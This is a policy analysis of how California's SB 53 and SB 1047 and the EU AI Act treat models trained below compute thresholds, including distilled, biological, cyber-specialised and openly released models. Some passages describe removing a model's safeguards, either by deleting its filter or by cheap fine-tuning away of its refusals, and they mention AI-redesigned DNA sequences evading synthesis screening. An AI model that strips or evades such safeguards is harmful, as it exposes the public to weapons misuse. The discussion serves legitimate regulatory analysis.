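*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists four techniques, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, for building a model with frontier abilities below a training compute threshold. Three reuse existing models. A developer can fine-tune a smaller trained model, take components from other models, or enlarge a trained model and continue training it. The fourth is to use an unusually large amount of inference compute.

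SB 53 partly closes the first three routes by requiring a developer who modifies an existing foundation model to count the compute from the original training run. The total can still fall below the threshold. If a company enlarged DeepSeek-V3 and trained it with another 2 × 10^25 operations, the total would be about 2.3 × 10^25, less than a quarter of California's threshold. It is less clear whether the rule applies to a company that takes only the part of a large model that interprets images and attaches it to its own model, because the company may not have modified "a preceding foundation model."

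Distillation leaves a wider gap, because the student is a separate model and the act has no rule on counting the teacher's training compute. Suppose a teacher has a trillion parameters and took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. It generates a trillion tokens of text, at two operations per parameter per token, which takes 2 × 10^24 operations. The developer then trains a student with 30 billion parameters on that text, which takes 6 × (30 × 10^9) × 10^12, or about 1.8 × 10^23 operations. Together, generating the text and training the student take about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, roughly a ninetieth of the teacher's training compute. The student would exceed either threshold only if the law also counted the teacher's training.

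Epoch AI raises the same question about its own estimates, asking whether a small model's training compute should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated its data. This is a choice of definition for researchers, but a law that counted the larger model's compute could classify a tiny model trained only to summarise emails as a frontier model. New York's abandoned clause on distilled models addressed this by covering only those that had cost at least a minimum amount.

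Some companies that train large models also train capable small ones. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used less than 10^25 operations to train o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, the smaller versions of its reasoning models, and probably more to train the full-sized o1 and o3.

### Inference compute

The remaining technique, letting a model reason for longer or try each problem many times, requires no extra training. Ansari writes that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 with this technique. That hundredfold reduction is an illustration, not a measurement, and both sides in the debate over compute thresholds cite a much smaller one, of 5 to 20 times.

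Gundlach and colleagues use a simple model, taken from earlier work, of the trade-off between training compute and inference compute, in which performance depends on the two multiplied together. An AI model trained with 10^25 operations would then match one trained with 10^26 if it used ten times as much compute on each answer.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many answers the owner needs. Take a model with 100 billion parameters that normally writes 10,000 tokens for a hard question. Each answer takes about 2 × 10^15 operations, so writing ten times as many tokens adds 1.8 × 10^16. The smaller training run saved 9 × 10^25 operations, which equals the extra operations for five billion answers.

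A company with hundreds of millions of customers might reach that number fairly soon, so it has good reason to pay for the larger training run. Someone planning a single attack may need only a few thousand good answers. Extra inference would cost that person nearly nothing compared with extra training, so this gap is widest for the kind of misuse the laws address.

Software around a model can also make it more capable without changing its training compute. Ansari notes that a modest model can become a powerful agent when a developer gives it tools, a lasting memory and a way to keep working through a task. Someone other than the model's developer may have added this software.

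### Will small models catch up?

Gundlach and colleagues argue that models made on small budgets will eventually perform almost as well as the best ones. They start from a scaling law for prediction error:

L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here C is training compute, adjusted for better algorithms, and 1.7 is the error that no amount of compute removes. Each doubling of C reduces the error by less than the last.

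They then compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on a training run with a leader whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold, so the small developer's effective compute grows about 3.9-fold a year and the leader's about 14-fold. With these numbers, the gap in prediction error widens to about 0.20 after a little over three years, then shrinks to about 0.09 after ten. It shrinks because less error remains for extra compute to remove, even though the leader's compute advantage grows every year.

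If this is right, a fixed compute threshold would miss the part of the small developer's progress that comes from better algorithms. Only the rest, a 1.4-fold improvement from better chips, raises the developer's count of operations.

The evidence is mixed on whether models trained with little compute are catching up with the best models. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best models costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens with the best at any price, and found that the gap between their scores on a general knowledge test had narrowed a lot. However, a model can be cheap to run because its developer distilled it from an expensive one, so this doesn't show that models trained with little compute are catching up. A comparison by number of parameters addresses the question more directly, but it was inconclusive, and if anything the gap was holding steady or growing.

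Small differences in error rates can also matter a great deal in long tasks. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time looks similar to one that does so 95% of the time on a test of single questions. On a 20-step task with no chance to correct mistakes, the first succeeds about 12% of the time and the second about 36%. Gundlach and colleagues find the same effect in their own model, where a leader keeps its advantage for longer on tasks with more steps. An intrusion into a well-defended network has many steps, so small models might remain poor at it for years after catching up on written tests. Gundlach and colleagues are also unsure whether their argument applies to models trained with reinforcement learning or synthetic data, since such training can teach skills that aren't in human text.

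Defenders of compute thresholds expect new dangers to appear first in the largest models, which leaves time to prepare. *Meek Models* is compatible with that view, because the leader stays ahead throughout. The value of the early warning then depends on how long it lasts.

Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, gives one rough answer. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was released a month earlier and scored 140.4. The best score had recently been rising by about 15 points a year, so Kimi K2 was about eight months behind, or between six and eleven months allowing for the uncertainty in its score. The index measures general ability, and the lag could be quite different for help with a weapon or a cyberattack. But eight months is much less than the two years that the threefold rate of algorithmic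 progress suggests, and it is a short time in which to develop a vaccine or repair a country's hospital computers.

GPT-5 is a more direct problem for the defenders. If the estimates are right, OpenAI's new abilities in 2025 first appeared in a model trained with less compute than its predecessor, and below California's threshold. Epoch AI regards this as temporary. Once post-training makes up a large share of training compute, developers can't keep multiplying it without multiplying the total, so Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. On that view, the defenders' pattern will mostly hold but will break whenever somebody finds a much more efficient method, which is also when developers know least about what their models can do.

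California's legislators conceded in finding (n) of SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, that models "behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future. That description fits a model like DeepSeek-V3 reasonably well, but not GPT-5, which was at the frontier when it came out and may have fallen below the threshold because OpenAI had trained it efficiently.

The act's yearly review may not help with either kind of model. Under it, the Department of Technology must recommend a definition of "frontier model" that applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The department must also consider whether outsiders can check who is covered, which could lead it to choose a measure other than compute. But if it keeps compute and bases the threshold on the largest training runs as they grow, it will recommend raising the threshold. The law would then no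 longer cover models like Grok-3, though they would be just as capable as they are now.

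## Are specialised models such as biological design tools covered?

DeepSeek-V3 falls outside SB 53 only because its training used too little compute, so the legislature could cover it by lowering the threshold. That might not work for a biological design tool, a specialised model that predicts or designs proteins, genomes or similar structures. SB 53 can exclude such a model both because it uses too little compute and because it isn't general. Newsom raised the problem of small, specialised models when he vetoed SB 1047, but SB 53, which he signed a year later, excludes them more firmly because it added the requirement that a model be general.

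### What the tools do and how much compute they use

Evo 2, from the nonprofit Arc Institute and its partners, learns to predict the next letter of DNA, much as a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes training it on 9.3 trillion DNA letters from every major branch of life. The model can estimate whether a mutation is likely to be harmful, including in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. It can also write new DNA sequences as long as the genome of a simple bacterium.

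*ESM3*, EvolutionaryScale's account of its protein model of the same name, describes how the company used the model to design a new fluorescent protein. Proteins of this type make jellyfish glow, and biologists use them as research tools. The company tested 96 designs in the laboratory, found a dim but unusual one, had the model continue from it and tested 96 more. The best was about as bright as natural fluorescent proteins, although only 58% of its sequence matched that of its closest known relative.

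These are among the largest biological models with published compute figures, but are still well below both thresholds. The table also includes xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap.

| Model | Works with | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the EU's 10^25 | Share of California's 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 (40 billion parameters) | DNA | 2.25 × 10^24 | 22.5% | 2.25% |
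| ESM3 (98 billion) | Proteins | 1.07 × 10^24 | 10.7% | 1.07% |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B (100 billion) | Proteins | 6 × 10^23 | 6% | 0.6% |

Most tools are much smaller. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Compute figures were available for only a small share of them, and ranged from 10^17 to about 10^24 FLOP.

The largest biological tools do not seem to have reached the thresholds, although their earlier growth suggested they would by now. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, written before Evo 2 came out, found that training compute for these models had grown 8- to 10-fold a year for six years. At the lower rate, a successor to xTrimoPGLM-100B, which finished training in June 2023, would have passed 10^25 in late 2024 and 10^26 around the end of 2025. In its newer survey, Epoch AI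 estimates that the largest biological training runs used about 100 times less compute than those of the leading general models, and thinks the supply of good data limits progress more than compute does.

### The generality clause

SB 1047 did not require a model to be general, so it would have covered a protein model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations at a cost of $150 million, but no such protein model existed. Evo 2 would have needed 44 times its compute to qualify, so Newsom was right that the bill missed the specialised models of the time.

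To count as a foundation model under the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a model must meet every part of the definition, including "generality of output". A tool that only predicts protein shapes fails this test, even if its developer used 10^28 operations to train it.

Evo 2 is harder to classify. Its developers call it a "biological foundation model", its data come from across all of life, and scientists can adapt it to many tasks. But it produces only DNA sequences, which a court probably wouldn't regard as general output. The act doesn't define "broad" or "generality", so the question remains open, and it could matter if somebody trained a much larger version.

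The EU's rules also require a model to be general-purpose, and Evo 2 and ESM3 may not be, even though both exceed the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. If they aren't, the Commission can't designate them as having systemic risk either. Designation is the EU's main remedy for dangerous models trained with little compute, but it doesn't extend to narrow ones.

California's revenue test also limits coverage. Universities produce most of the publicly documented biological models, according to Epoch AI, and those with too little revenue would be exempt from most duties even if their models passed the other tests.

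### How dangerous are these tools?

The broadest assessment is the Global Risk Index, by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The researchers found 1,131 AI-enabled biological tools in eight categories, such as protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of pathogens' properties (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). They scored 57 of the most advanced on their maturity, availability and abilities relevant to misuse.

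RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 of the 57 tools as red, meaning high concern, and another 15 as amber. Several of the red tools can help predict which mutations might let a pandemic pathogen escape immunity, which is also useful for designing vaccines. Zakaria reports that more than 60% of the red tools, or at least eight of the 13, are open source.

The index is for choosing tools to test more closely. A red rating is a judgement about what a tool could contribute to misuse, and nobody has measured how much the tool would help an actual attacker. The researchers also picked the 57 tools because they were advanced, so the results don't show that a quarter of all biological tools are dangerous.

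Other researchers used generative models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and then made the viruses in the laboratory. According to Zakaria's summary, the viruses could infect and kill *E. coli*. BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics* (2025) reports that the researchers made 16 new viruses, several more infectious than their natural templates.

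This is good evidence that AI can design a whole working virus, a much harder task than altering one protein. It's weaker evidence about pandemics, because bacteriophages don't infect people. Specialists with a laboratory ran the experiment, so we can infer little from it about what anyone else could do with the same models.

A third piece of evidence concerns one of the main defences, the software that companies making DNA to order use to check whether customers are asking for something dangerous. Microsoft researchers found that this software could miss sequences that AI had redesigned to look harmless while preserving a harmful protein's structure, and their finding led to better detection methods. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of general models, wrote in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* that upgraded software can detect "some" AI-altered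 sequences and will need continual updating. Someone who got past the check would still have to turn the DNA into a working weapon.

Before releasing Evo 2, its developers tried to remove its most worrying ability by leaving viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the training data. They kept bacteriophages, which infect bacteria. Brixi and colleagues then found that the model's scores for proteins from human viruses did not correlate with how well those proteins worked in experiments. When they prompted the model to generate such proteins, the results were close to random.

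The protection is imperfect, because anyone can download Evo 2 and, as its developers acknowledge, further training might restore what they left out. The test also shows that training compute is a poor measure of danger in biology. Evo 2 used more compute than any other biological model in the table, yet it is nearly useless for human viruses because of the data its developers excluded. A smaller model trained on that data could be more dangerous.

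Few developers take such precautions. Epoch AI found documented safeguards in 95% of leading language models but only 1.4% of the other models in its database. Epoch used language models for most of the labelling, but its staff checked every entry that reported a safeguard. The 1.4% figure is low for a group that includes models that predict the properties of pathogens, although many of the tools may not need safeguards.

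### Should the law focus on the tools or on general models?

The argument for regulating biological design tools starts from the fact that all of these laws list biological weapons as a hazard. Design tools work directly on the genes and proteins someone would use to make such a weapon, while general models mostly supply explanations. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* says that people would need design tools to create the new organisms that worry experts most. On this view, the laws require thorough assessment of models that can explain known biology but don't cover the models that could help create something more dangerous.

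The opposing view is that design tools are of little use to most people. A user has to choose the right tool, prepare its inputs, often write custom code, and interpret technical results. Then somebody has to make the design and test it. EvolutionaryScale, using its own model and a harmless target, needed two rounds of laboratory work to get one good fluorescent protein. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a 2024 review, similarly concluded that research on the subject was still at an early stage and that the models then available posed no immediate risk. The review is older than both the bacteriophage work and the Global Risk Index, so its conclusion about the tools should be reassessed.

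The two sides are partly worried about different people. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) reports that some experts at a policy meeting stressed how general models spread knowledge to more users, including malicious ones, while others thought design tools might raise the limit on what sophisticated groups can do. These views can both be true, because a beginner needs help with things that specialists already know, while a state weapons programme has specialists and might want a better design. Harvard's Belfer Center considers the lowering of barriers the most immediate danger.

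If that is right, there is a reasonable case for starting with general models, since they increasingly supply the expertise needed to use the tools. According to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), a user can now give a coding agent broad instructions and have it run biological software, fix errors and continue with little help. A June 2026 RAND assessment, cited by the Frontier Model Forum, found that agents can already choose and operate several biological tools at a basic level.

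SB 53 partly covers the use of a frontier model with a specialised biological tool. For example, a user might ask a frontier model to run an open protein-design tool and explain the results. If the model's help amounts to "expert-level assistance" in creating a biological weapon and contributes materially to the harm, the risk belongs in a large developer's assessment, even though the act does not cover the tool itself.

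That leaves two ways around the law. A specialist can use the tool without a frontier model, or a beginner can use it with a general model trained below the threshold. The second may be difficult, since Hong and colleagues found that the leading models of mid-2025 did not clearly help beginners. But their trial tested laboratory skills, so it doesn't show how much a newer agent would help someone use design software.

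Opponents of regulating the tools also point out that most are academic and open. A university laboratory has no compliance department, and nobody can withdraw a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. A rule could still apply before release, however, which weakens the second point. The evidence on openness is also mixed, as Epoch AI found that 58% of the models had open code for running them but only 23% had open parameters.

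Companies also developed a much larger share of the 72 models Epoch considers notable than of the rest. A rule aimed at a few advanced tools would therefore apply partly to companies and spare most academic laboratories. It would have to select tools by their capabilities or training data, because the compute figures don't separate the worrying ones from the others.

### The 10^23 threshold of 2023

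President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI gave biological models their own compute threshold. It required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but lowered the threshold to 10^23 for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", meaning mostly DNA, RNA or protein sequences. Developers had to tell the federal government about their training plans, their protection of the model's parameters, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. These thresholds were to apply until the Secretary of Commerce set a permanent definition.

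The training compute threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower than the general one. When Epoch AI checked, only xTrimoPGLM-100B exceeded it, by a factor of six, while more than a dozen models were within a factor of ten of it. Evo 2 used about 22 times the threshold amount of compute, and ESM3 used about 11 times that amount.

Epoch AI also identified a gap in the special threshold, which applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological data. Suppose a company trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and 40% of its data were biological sequences. About 2 × 10^25 operations would have gone into learning biology, 200 times the special threshold. But the company would not have had to report the model, because most of the data would not be biological and the total would be below 10^26. Galactica, a language model trained on scientific text and some biological data,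 used more than 10^23 operations but probably fell outside the biological threshold because its data were not primarily biological.

Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold made sense for biological design tools. They found little research on whether more compute reliably brings more risk in these tools, for which data quality matters much more. EvolutionaryScale says that ESM3 solved harder design problems as it grew, which suggests that compute has some effect, but the company sells access to the model.

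Heim and Koessler were also concerned about how many developers such a rule would cover, because these tools need about a hundredth as much compute as general models. If their estimate of $7 million for 10^25 operations scales in proportion, a run of 10^23 costs about $70,000. Epoch AI's figure for large biological runs implies a cost roughly ten times higher, but a well-funded laboratory could afford either. The order was proportionate in that it mainly required reports. But Heim and Koessler describe its duties as falling on companies, while universities produce most of the tools.

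President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the biological threshold. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* quotes his administration's AI Action Plan, published later that year, which still warned that AI "could create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens". The California, New York and Illinois laws have no such threshold, so the developer of a model like Evo 2 now has fewer duties under them than it would have had under the federal order.

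### Specialised cyber models

A model built to find and exploit weaknesses in software raises a different legal question. Developers usually make one by giving a general model further training, because the work requires reading code, following documentation and planning. Its compute count therefore starts with all the compute used to train the general model, whereas Evo 2's count started at zero because its developers had to start with DNA.

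Suppose a company trains a general model with 2 × 10^26 operations and then uses another 10^24 to specialise it in hacking. SB 53 counts both, so the total is 2.01 × 10^26 and the specialised version meets the compute test. The company could still argue that this version is no longer a foundation model, because it designed it for one kind of work and not for "generality of output".

The argument that specialising a model removes it from California's act seems weak. The model still learned from a broad data set and can probably still write an essay or summarise a contract. The act also requires a new transparency report when a developer releases "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", which suggests that legislators expected modified versions to remain covered. If specialised models were exempt, a company could reduce its duties by making a model better at causing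 one of the listed harms. But the act does not specify whether a model can lose its generality, and no court has settled the point.

This argument would not have arisen under SB 1047, which had no generality clause. In the text that AGORA reproduces, fine-tuning a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have produced a new covered model, whatever its purpose.

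The EU's count also includes the earlier training. Heim and Koessler quote a recital in the AI Act's explanatory preamble that counts the compute used before release for the original training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. A cyber model made from a general model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore exceed the EU's compute threshold, though its provider could still dispute whether it was general enough to be covered.

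A model specialised for hacking can fall outside California's SB 53 because it used too little training compute, whether or not it counts as general-purpose. For example, a company might take a model trained with 6.6 × 10^25 operations, the estimate for GPT-5, and train it on hacking for another 10^24. The total would be 6.7 × 10^25, about two-thirds of the act's threshold of 10^26. The act would not require the company to assess that model, however good it was at hacking.

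## What happens when a covered model is released openly or modified by others?

If a company trains its own model to hack, the law can hold that company responsible for the result. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, other people can train it to hack, and the law has to divide responsibility between them and the developer.

Suppose a Californian developer with annual revenue of $2 billion trains a general model with 2 × 10^26 operations. At $1 per 10^18 operations, the computing power costs $200 million, so the model would fall within the scope of SB 1047, SB 53 and the EU's rules. The developer publishes the parameters. Somebody removes the model's safeguards and shares the result, a software firm trains the model further, and an airline uses the firm's version to answer passengers' questions.

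### Publishing the parameters

Under SB 1047, the developer would have had to assess the model before publishing it, and could not have published it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the safety protocol also had to describe how the developer's tests dealt with "post-training modifications". These included fine-tuning the model, giving it tools and removing its safeguards, so the developer would have had to consider in advance the changes other people might make. The bill would also have voided licence terms that made downloaders liable for the developer's own violations.

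Under SB 1047, a developer had to be able to fully shut down a covered model's training and the copies the developer controlled. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* confirms that this duty did not extend to open-weight copies held by others. A developer can't shut down copies on other people's computers, so a duty covering every copy would in effect have banned open release of any covered model. Under the narrower duty, a developer could release a model openly if it passed the unreasonable-risk test.

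Under SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets outsiders use, change or copy it, or combine it with other programs. This closely matches open release, so the developer must publish a transparency report that includes summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. The act doesn't restrict the release itself. The developer's framework must also cover the security of "unreleased" parameters, but that requirement no longer applies to the model once anyone can download it.

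In the EU, uploading a model to a public repository counts as putting it on the market, and the developer is the provider, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Providers of smaller open-source models don't have to write technical documentation for regulators and other companies, or appoint a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere. To qualify for these exemptions, they must let anyone use, change and share the model without paying. They don't qualify if their licence bans commercial use or requires companies with very many users to buy a separate licence.

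The exemption for open models assumes that they are already transparent. The provider must still adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training content, because publishing parameters reveals little about either. For a model with systemic risk, the guidelines state only that an open licence is not enough for an exemption, but the same reasoning explains why. Publishing the parameters neither reveals whether the model can help someone make a nerve agent nor prevents it from doing so.

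The developer in the example has the full set of safety duties because its model was trained with twenty times the EU's threshold, and open release makes those duties harder to meet. In the earlier example of a 3 × 10^25 model, refusals and a filter cut novices' success at hazardous laboratory tasks from 55% to 12%. Someone who downloads an open model can leave out the filter and train away the refusals, so the developer should base its release decision on a success rate close to 55%.

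### Removing the safeguards

A person can remove safeguards by deleting a separate filter or by fine-tuning the model until it stops refusing. The difference mattered under SB 1047, which applied its release ban to covered models and to "covered model derivatives". A derivative was one of the following:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model;
- a copy with modifications "unrelated to fine-tuning";
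- a copy that someone had fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million;
- a copy combined with other software.

A copy with its filter removed is a derivative. But a copy fine-tuned for $100 to stop refusing is not, because the fine-tuning costs too little for the third item and the copy doesn't fit the first two. Taken literally, the definition omits one of the cheapest ways to make a model dangerous. At the assumed price, $10 million buys 10^25 operations, so the third item covers only fine-tuning that uses between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations. If computing cost less than a third as much, the third item would cover nothing.

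Legal commentary read the clause differently. The law firm Pillsbury lists fine-tuned copies as derivatives without mentioning a minimum cost, and the section-by-section summary counts any modified version as a derivative. Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047* says the original developer stays responsible for fine-tuning that costs less than $10 million. Foley & Lardner (2024), describing the July 2024 version, counts copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations as derivatives and also mentions no minimum cost.

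The final wording therefore looks like a drafting mistake. The bill used the same $10 million figure to decide when fine-tuning created a new covered model. That rule protected small firms, since anyone who spent less was not a developer and had no obligations. Legislators seem to have repeated the condition in the definition of a derivative, where it also relieved the original developer of responsibility for fine-tunes below that amount.

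The mistake might not have mattered much. The duty to test for later modifications applied however little those modifications cost, and the release ban also applied if the original model would "materially enable" a critical harm. The attorney general could have argued that a model anyone can turn into a weapons adviser for $100 already poses an unreasonable risk. The developer could have replied that the definition of a derivative left out such copies. Newsom vetoed the bill, so no court had to decide.

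Under SB 53, the original developer may have to report harm caused with the stripped model. If someone used it to make a chemical weapon that killed 60 people, the developer would have 15 days from discovering the incident to report it, provided that an incident involving a copy altered by someone else still "pertains" to one of the developer's own frontier models. The act also requires developers to report unauthorised modification of parameters that leads to injury, but that hardly fits a model whose licence lets anyone modify it.

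The act also requires a new transparency report for "a substantially modified version" of a frontier model. The Substack post *More on SB 53* raises the question of whether the original developer must publish one when someone else modifies the model. The developer may not know about the changes, and the person who made them may be anonymous. The original developer probably doesn't have to report, because the act places that duty on a frontier developer that deploys the modified version, and here the other person deploys it. But if that person isn't a frontier developer, nobody has to report on the modified version.

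The EU's guidelines make a modifier the provider of the new model if the change significantly affects its "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". Removing safeguards can affect systemic risk. However, the Commission's indicator of a significant change is whether the modifier used more than a third of the original model's training compute, and the $100 job uses 10^20 operations, or one two-millionth of that compute. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes the one-third figure as a rule of thumb and significant change as the core test, so the Commission could still treat the person who ran the job as a provider. However, it would be hard to find someone who had shared the modified model anonymously.

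Responsibility would otherwise stay with the original provider. The guidelines justify the one-third rule partly on the grounds that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how heavier modifications will change the risk. This implies that it should foresee many lighter ones, including the removal of safeguards.

### Fine-tuning by another firm

The software firm's case depends on how much training it does. Early critiques of SB 1047, such as *Thoughts on SB 1047*, objected that the bill didn't reasonably define when a derivative became a new model. Legislators first responded with a relative threshold, in an amendment quoted in Zvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, under which a model stopped being a derivative after fine-tuning with more than 25% of the original compute. The final bill used fixed figures instead. If the software firm fine-tuned the model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations,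 at a cost of more than $10 million, its version would be a new covered model and the firm would be its developer.

The EU's one-third rule is relative. If the original developer trained N parameters on D tokens, and the modifier trains the same parameters on d more, the standard formula gives

6Nd / 6ND = d / D

The number of parameters cancels out, so the rule roughly depends on whether the modifier used more than a third as much data as the original developer. The Commission chose it to treat large and small models alike. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the cutoff is about 6.7 × 10^25. The software firm could therefore modify the model using 5 × 10^25 operations, five times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, without becoming a provider under the rule.

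If the firm can't find out or estimate the original compute, it must instead compare its own compute with a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which in this example is one-twentieth of the usual figure. An original developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore make other companies responsible for much smaller changes.

A firm that becomes the provider of a modified model has to document only its own changes, unless the original model has systemic risk. In that case, the firm must notify the Commission and meet all the safety duties, as *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains.

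If the original model is below the compute threshold, a modified version can exceed it and leave nobody responsible. Suppose the original took 9 × 10^24 operations to train. A firm that adds 4 × 10^24 has used 44% of the original compute, so it becomes a provider under the one-third rule. The guidelines also count the compute behind any parameters the firm reused, which brings the total to 1.3 × 10^25 and puts the model in the upper layer. If the firm adds 2 × 10^24 instead, the total of 1.1 × 10^25 is also above the threshold, but the firm isn't a provider because it has used only 22% of the original compute. The original developer's own model remains below the threshold.

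Under the guidelines, a developer that builds parts of an existing model into its own must also count the compute used to train those parts. A developer that distils a model can leave out the compute used to train the original model, but must count the compute used to generate training data if those data aren't public.

### Whose compute counts under SB 53?

SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later changes "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* both describe the count as cumulative, but neither discusses whether one company must include compute used by another.

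Under Curl's reading of the clause in Lawfare, Airbnb might become a frontier developer if it fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, even though it isn't trying to advance AI.

Even if Airbnb's version of Qwen is a frontier model, Airbnb may not be a frontier developer. The definition of a frontier developer covers a person who has trained a frontier model "with respect to which the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. This could be read to count only the compute Airbnb used for its own fine-tuning, not the compute Alibaba used to train Qwen.

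The text of this definition better fits the narrow reading, which counts only the compute that the person used, although no court has ruled on the question. The state could argue for a broad reading because the definition refers to the "technical specifications" for a frontier model, which include the cumulative count. But that reading would make the words "the person has used" almost redundant. It would also make someone who spent $100 removing the safeguards from a frontier model a frontier developer, who would have to publish a transparency report.

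However, Curl warns that if the count isn't cumulative, companies such as Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI could fine-tune open-weight models and offer near-frontier abilities with little oversight. In the example, the transparency report describes the model the original developer published, and nobody has to assess the software firm's version.

The table shows whether the firm would be responsible for its own version of the 2 × 10^26 model. The column for SB 53's broad reading counts the original developer's compute as well as the firm's, while the column for the narrow reading counts only the firm's.

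| Firm's own training | Cost | SB 1047 | SB 53, broad reading | SB 53, narrow reading | EU one-third rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | $100 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 2 × 10^25 | $20 million | No | Yes | No | No |
| 4 × 10^25 | $40 million | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 8 × 10^25 | $80 million | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | $120 million | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In March 2026, Cursor confirmed that it had built its coding model Composer 2 on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that about a quarter of Composer 2's training compute came from the original model, so Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as Moonshot's. That is about nine times the EU's threshold for treating a modifier as a provider. The ratio is less certain because The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new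 coding model* (2026) gives the quarter as a share of pretraining. For Composer 2.5, released two months later on the same base, *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share of total compute at 85%, or about 5.7 times the original model's compute.

With a share that large, the two readings of SB 53 almost always give the same answer. If Moonshot used B operations, the total for Composer 2.5 is about 6.7 × B, of which Cursor's part is about 5.7 × B. The readings differ only if B is between about 1.5 × 10^25 and 1.8 × 10^25. The choice of reading matters much more for companies like Airbnb, whose fine-tuning would probably be a tiny share of the total.

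Cursor didn't disclose at first that it had built its model from Kimi K2.5. According to The Decoder, this came out after Moonshot employees examined Cursor's model. A regulator can't add up the compute used to train such a model without knowing which earlier model the company started from.

### Use in a product

The airline has not trained a model, so SB 53 gives it no duties. Under SB 1047, its product would have contained a derivative, because it combined a copy of the model with other software. But the airline would have had no safety duties, because the bill put those on developers, apart from some customer checks required of companies that run large computing clusters.

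The EU may treat the airline as the provider of an AI system, meaning a finished product that contains a model. Other parts of the AI Act apply to such systems, while the duties for the model itself normally stay with its developer. However, a developer can clearly exclude the EU from the places where others may distribute or use its model. A company that then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU anyway becomes the model's provider. An exclusion in the licence can therefore shift the model duties to the airline.

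### The dispute over open release

Opponents of SB 1047 argued that a developer can't take responsibility for changes that strangers make to its model. Techdirt's *SB 1047: California’s Recipe For AI Stagnation* argued that developers would struggle to rule out unforeseen hazards, "especially those arising from third-party developed derivatives", and would worry constantly about legal risk. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and close an account, but it can't do either with a downloaded copy. Someone may also improve the model two years later in a way that no test could have anticipated.

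Supporters replied that the original developer is the last party able to test the model before copies spread. The developer can cheaply imitate the most likely attack by training away the model's refusals and measuring what it will then do. Placing the duty on the developer also spares the many small companies that build on open models. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, which discusses an early draft, says that safety is Meta's issue when someone starts with Llama 3 400B.

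Supporters have the better argument about foreseeable changes. The final bill required reasonable care rather than certainty, and it excluded harms that the developer's actions had not caused or materially enabled. According to the section-by-section summary, judges would often have asked whether the attacker could have done the same thing anyway. A developer would have had a good defence if someone combined its model with an invention nobody expected, but a poor one if someone removed the model's refusals.

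The opponents are right that SB 1047 would have been harder on open models. If a closed model fails its assessment, the developer can add filters and monitor users. The developer of an open model has to remove the dangerous ability from the model, as Evo 2's developers tried to do, or withhold the parameters. Above some level of ability, SB 1047's release ban would therefore have banned open release in effect. That is a heavy restriction, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. SB 53 lets the developer decide whether to release the model.

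### Low-revenue and foreign developers

If the original developer had revenue of $50 million, it would have only SB 53's lighter duties and would face no civil penalty for breaking them. It could publish the model's parameters without assessing catastrophic risk.

Open release may keep a developer's revenue low, because customers can run the model without paying the developer. The legislature wrote in SB 53's findings that it wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", but a small company that has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations may not be behind the frontier. SB 1047 would have applied in full to such a company, and the EU's safety duties do apply to it. A laboratory owned by a large group doesn't benefit from SB 53's exemption for low revenue, because the act counts the revenue of its affiliates.

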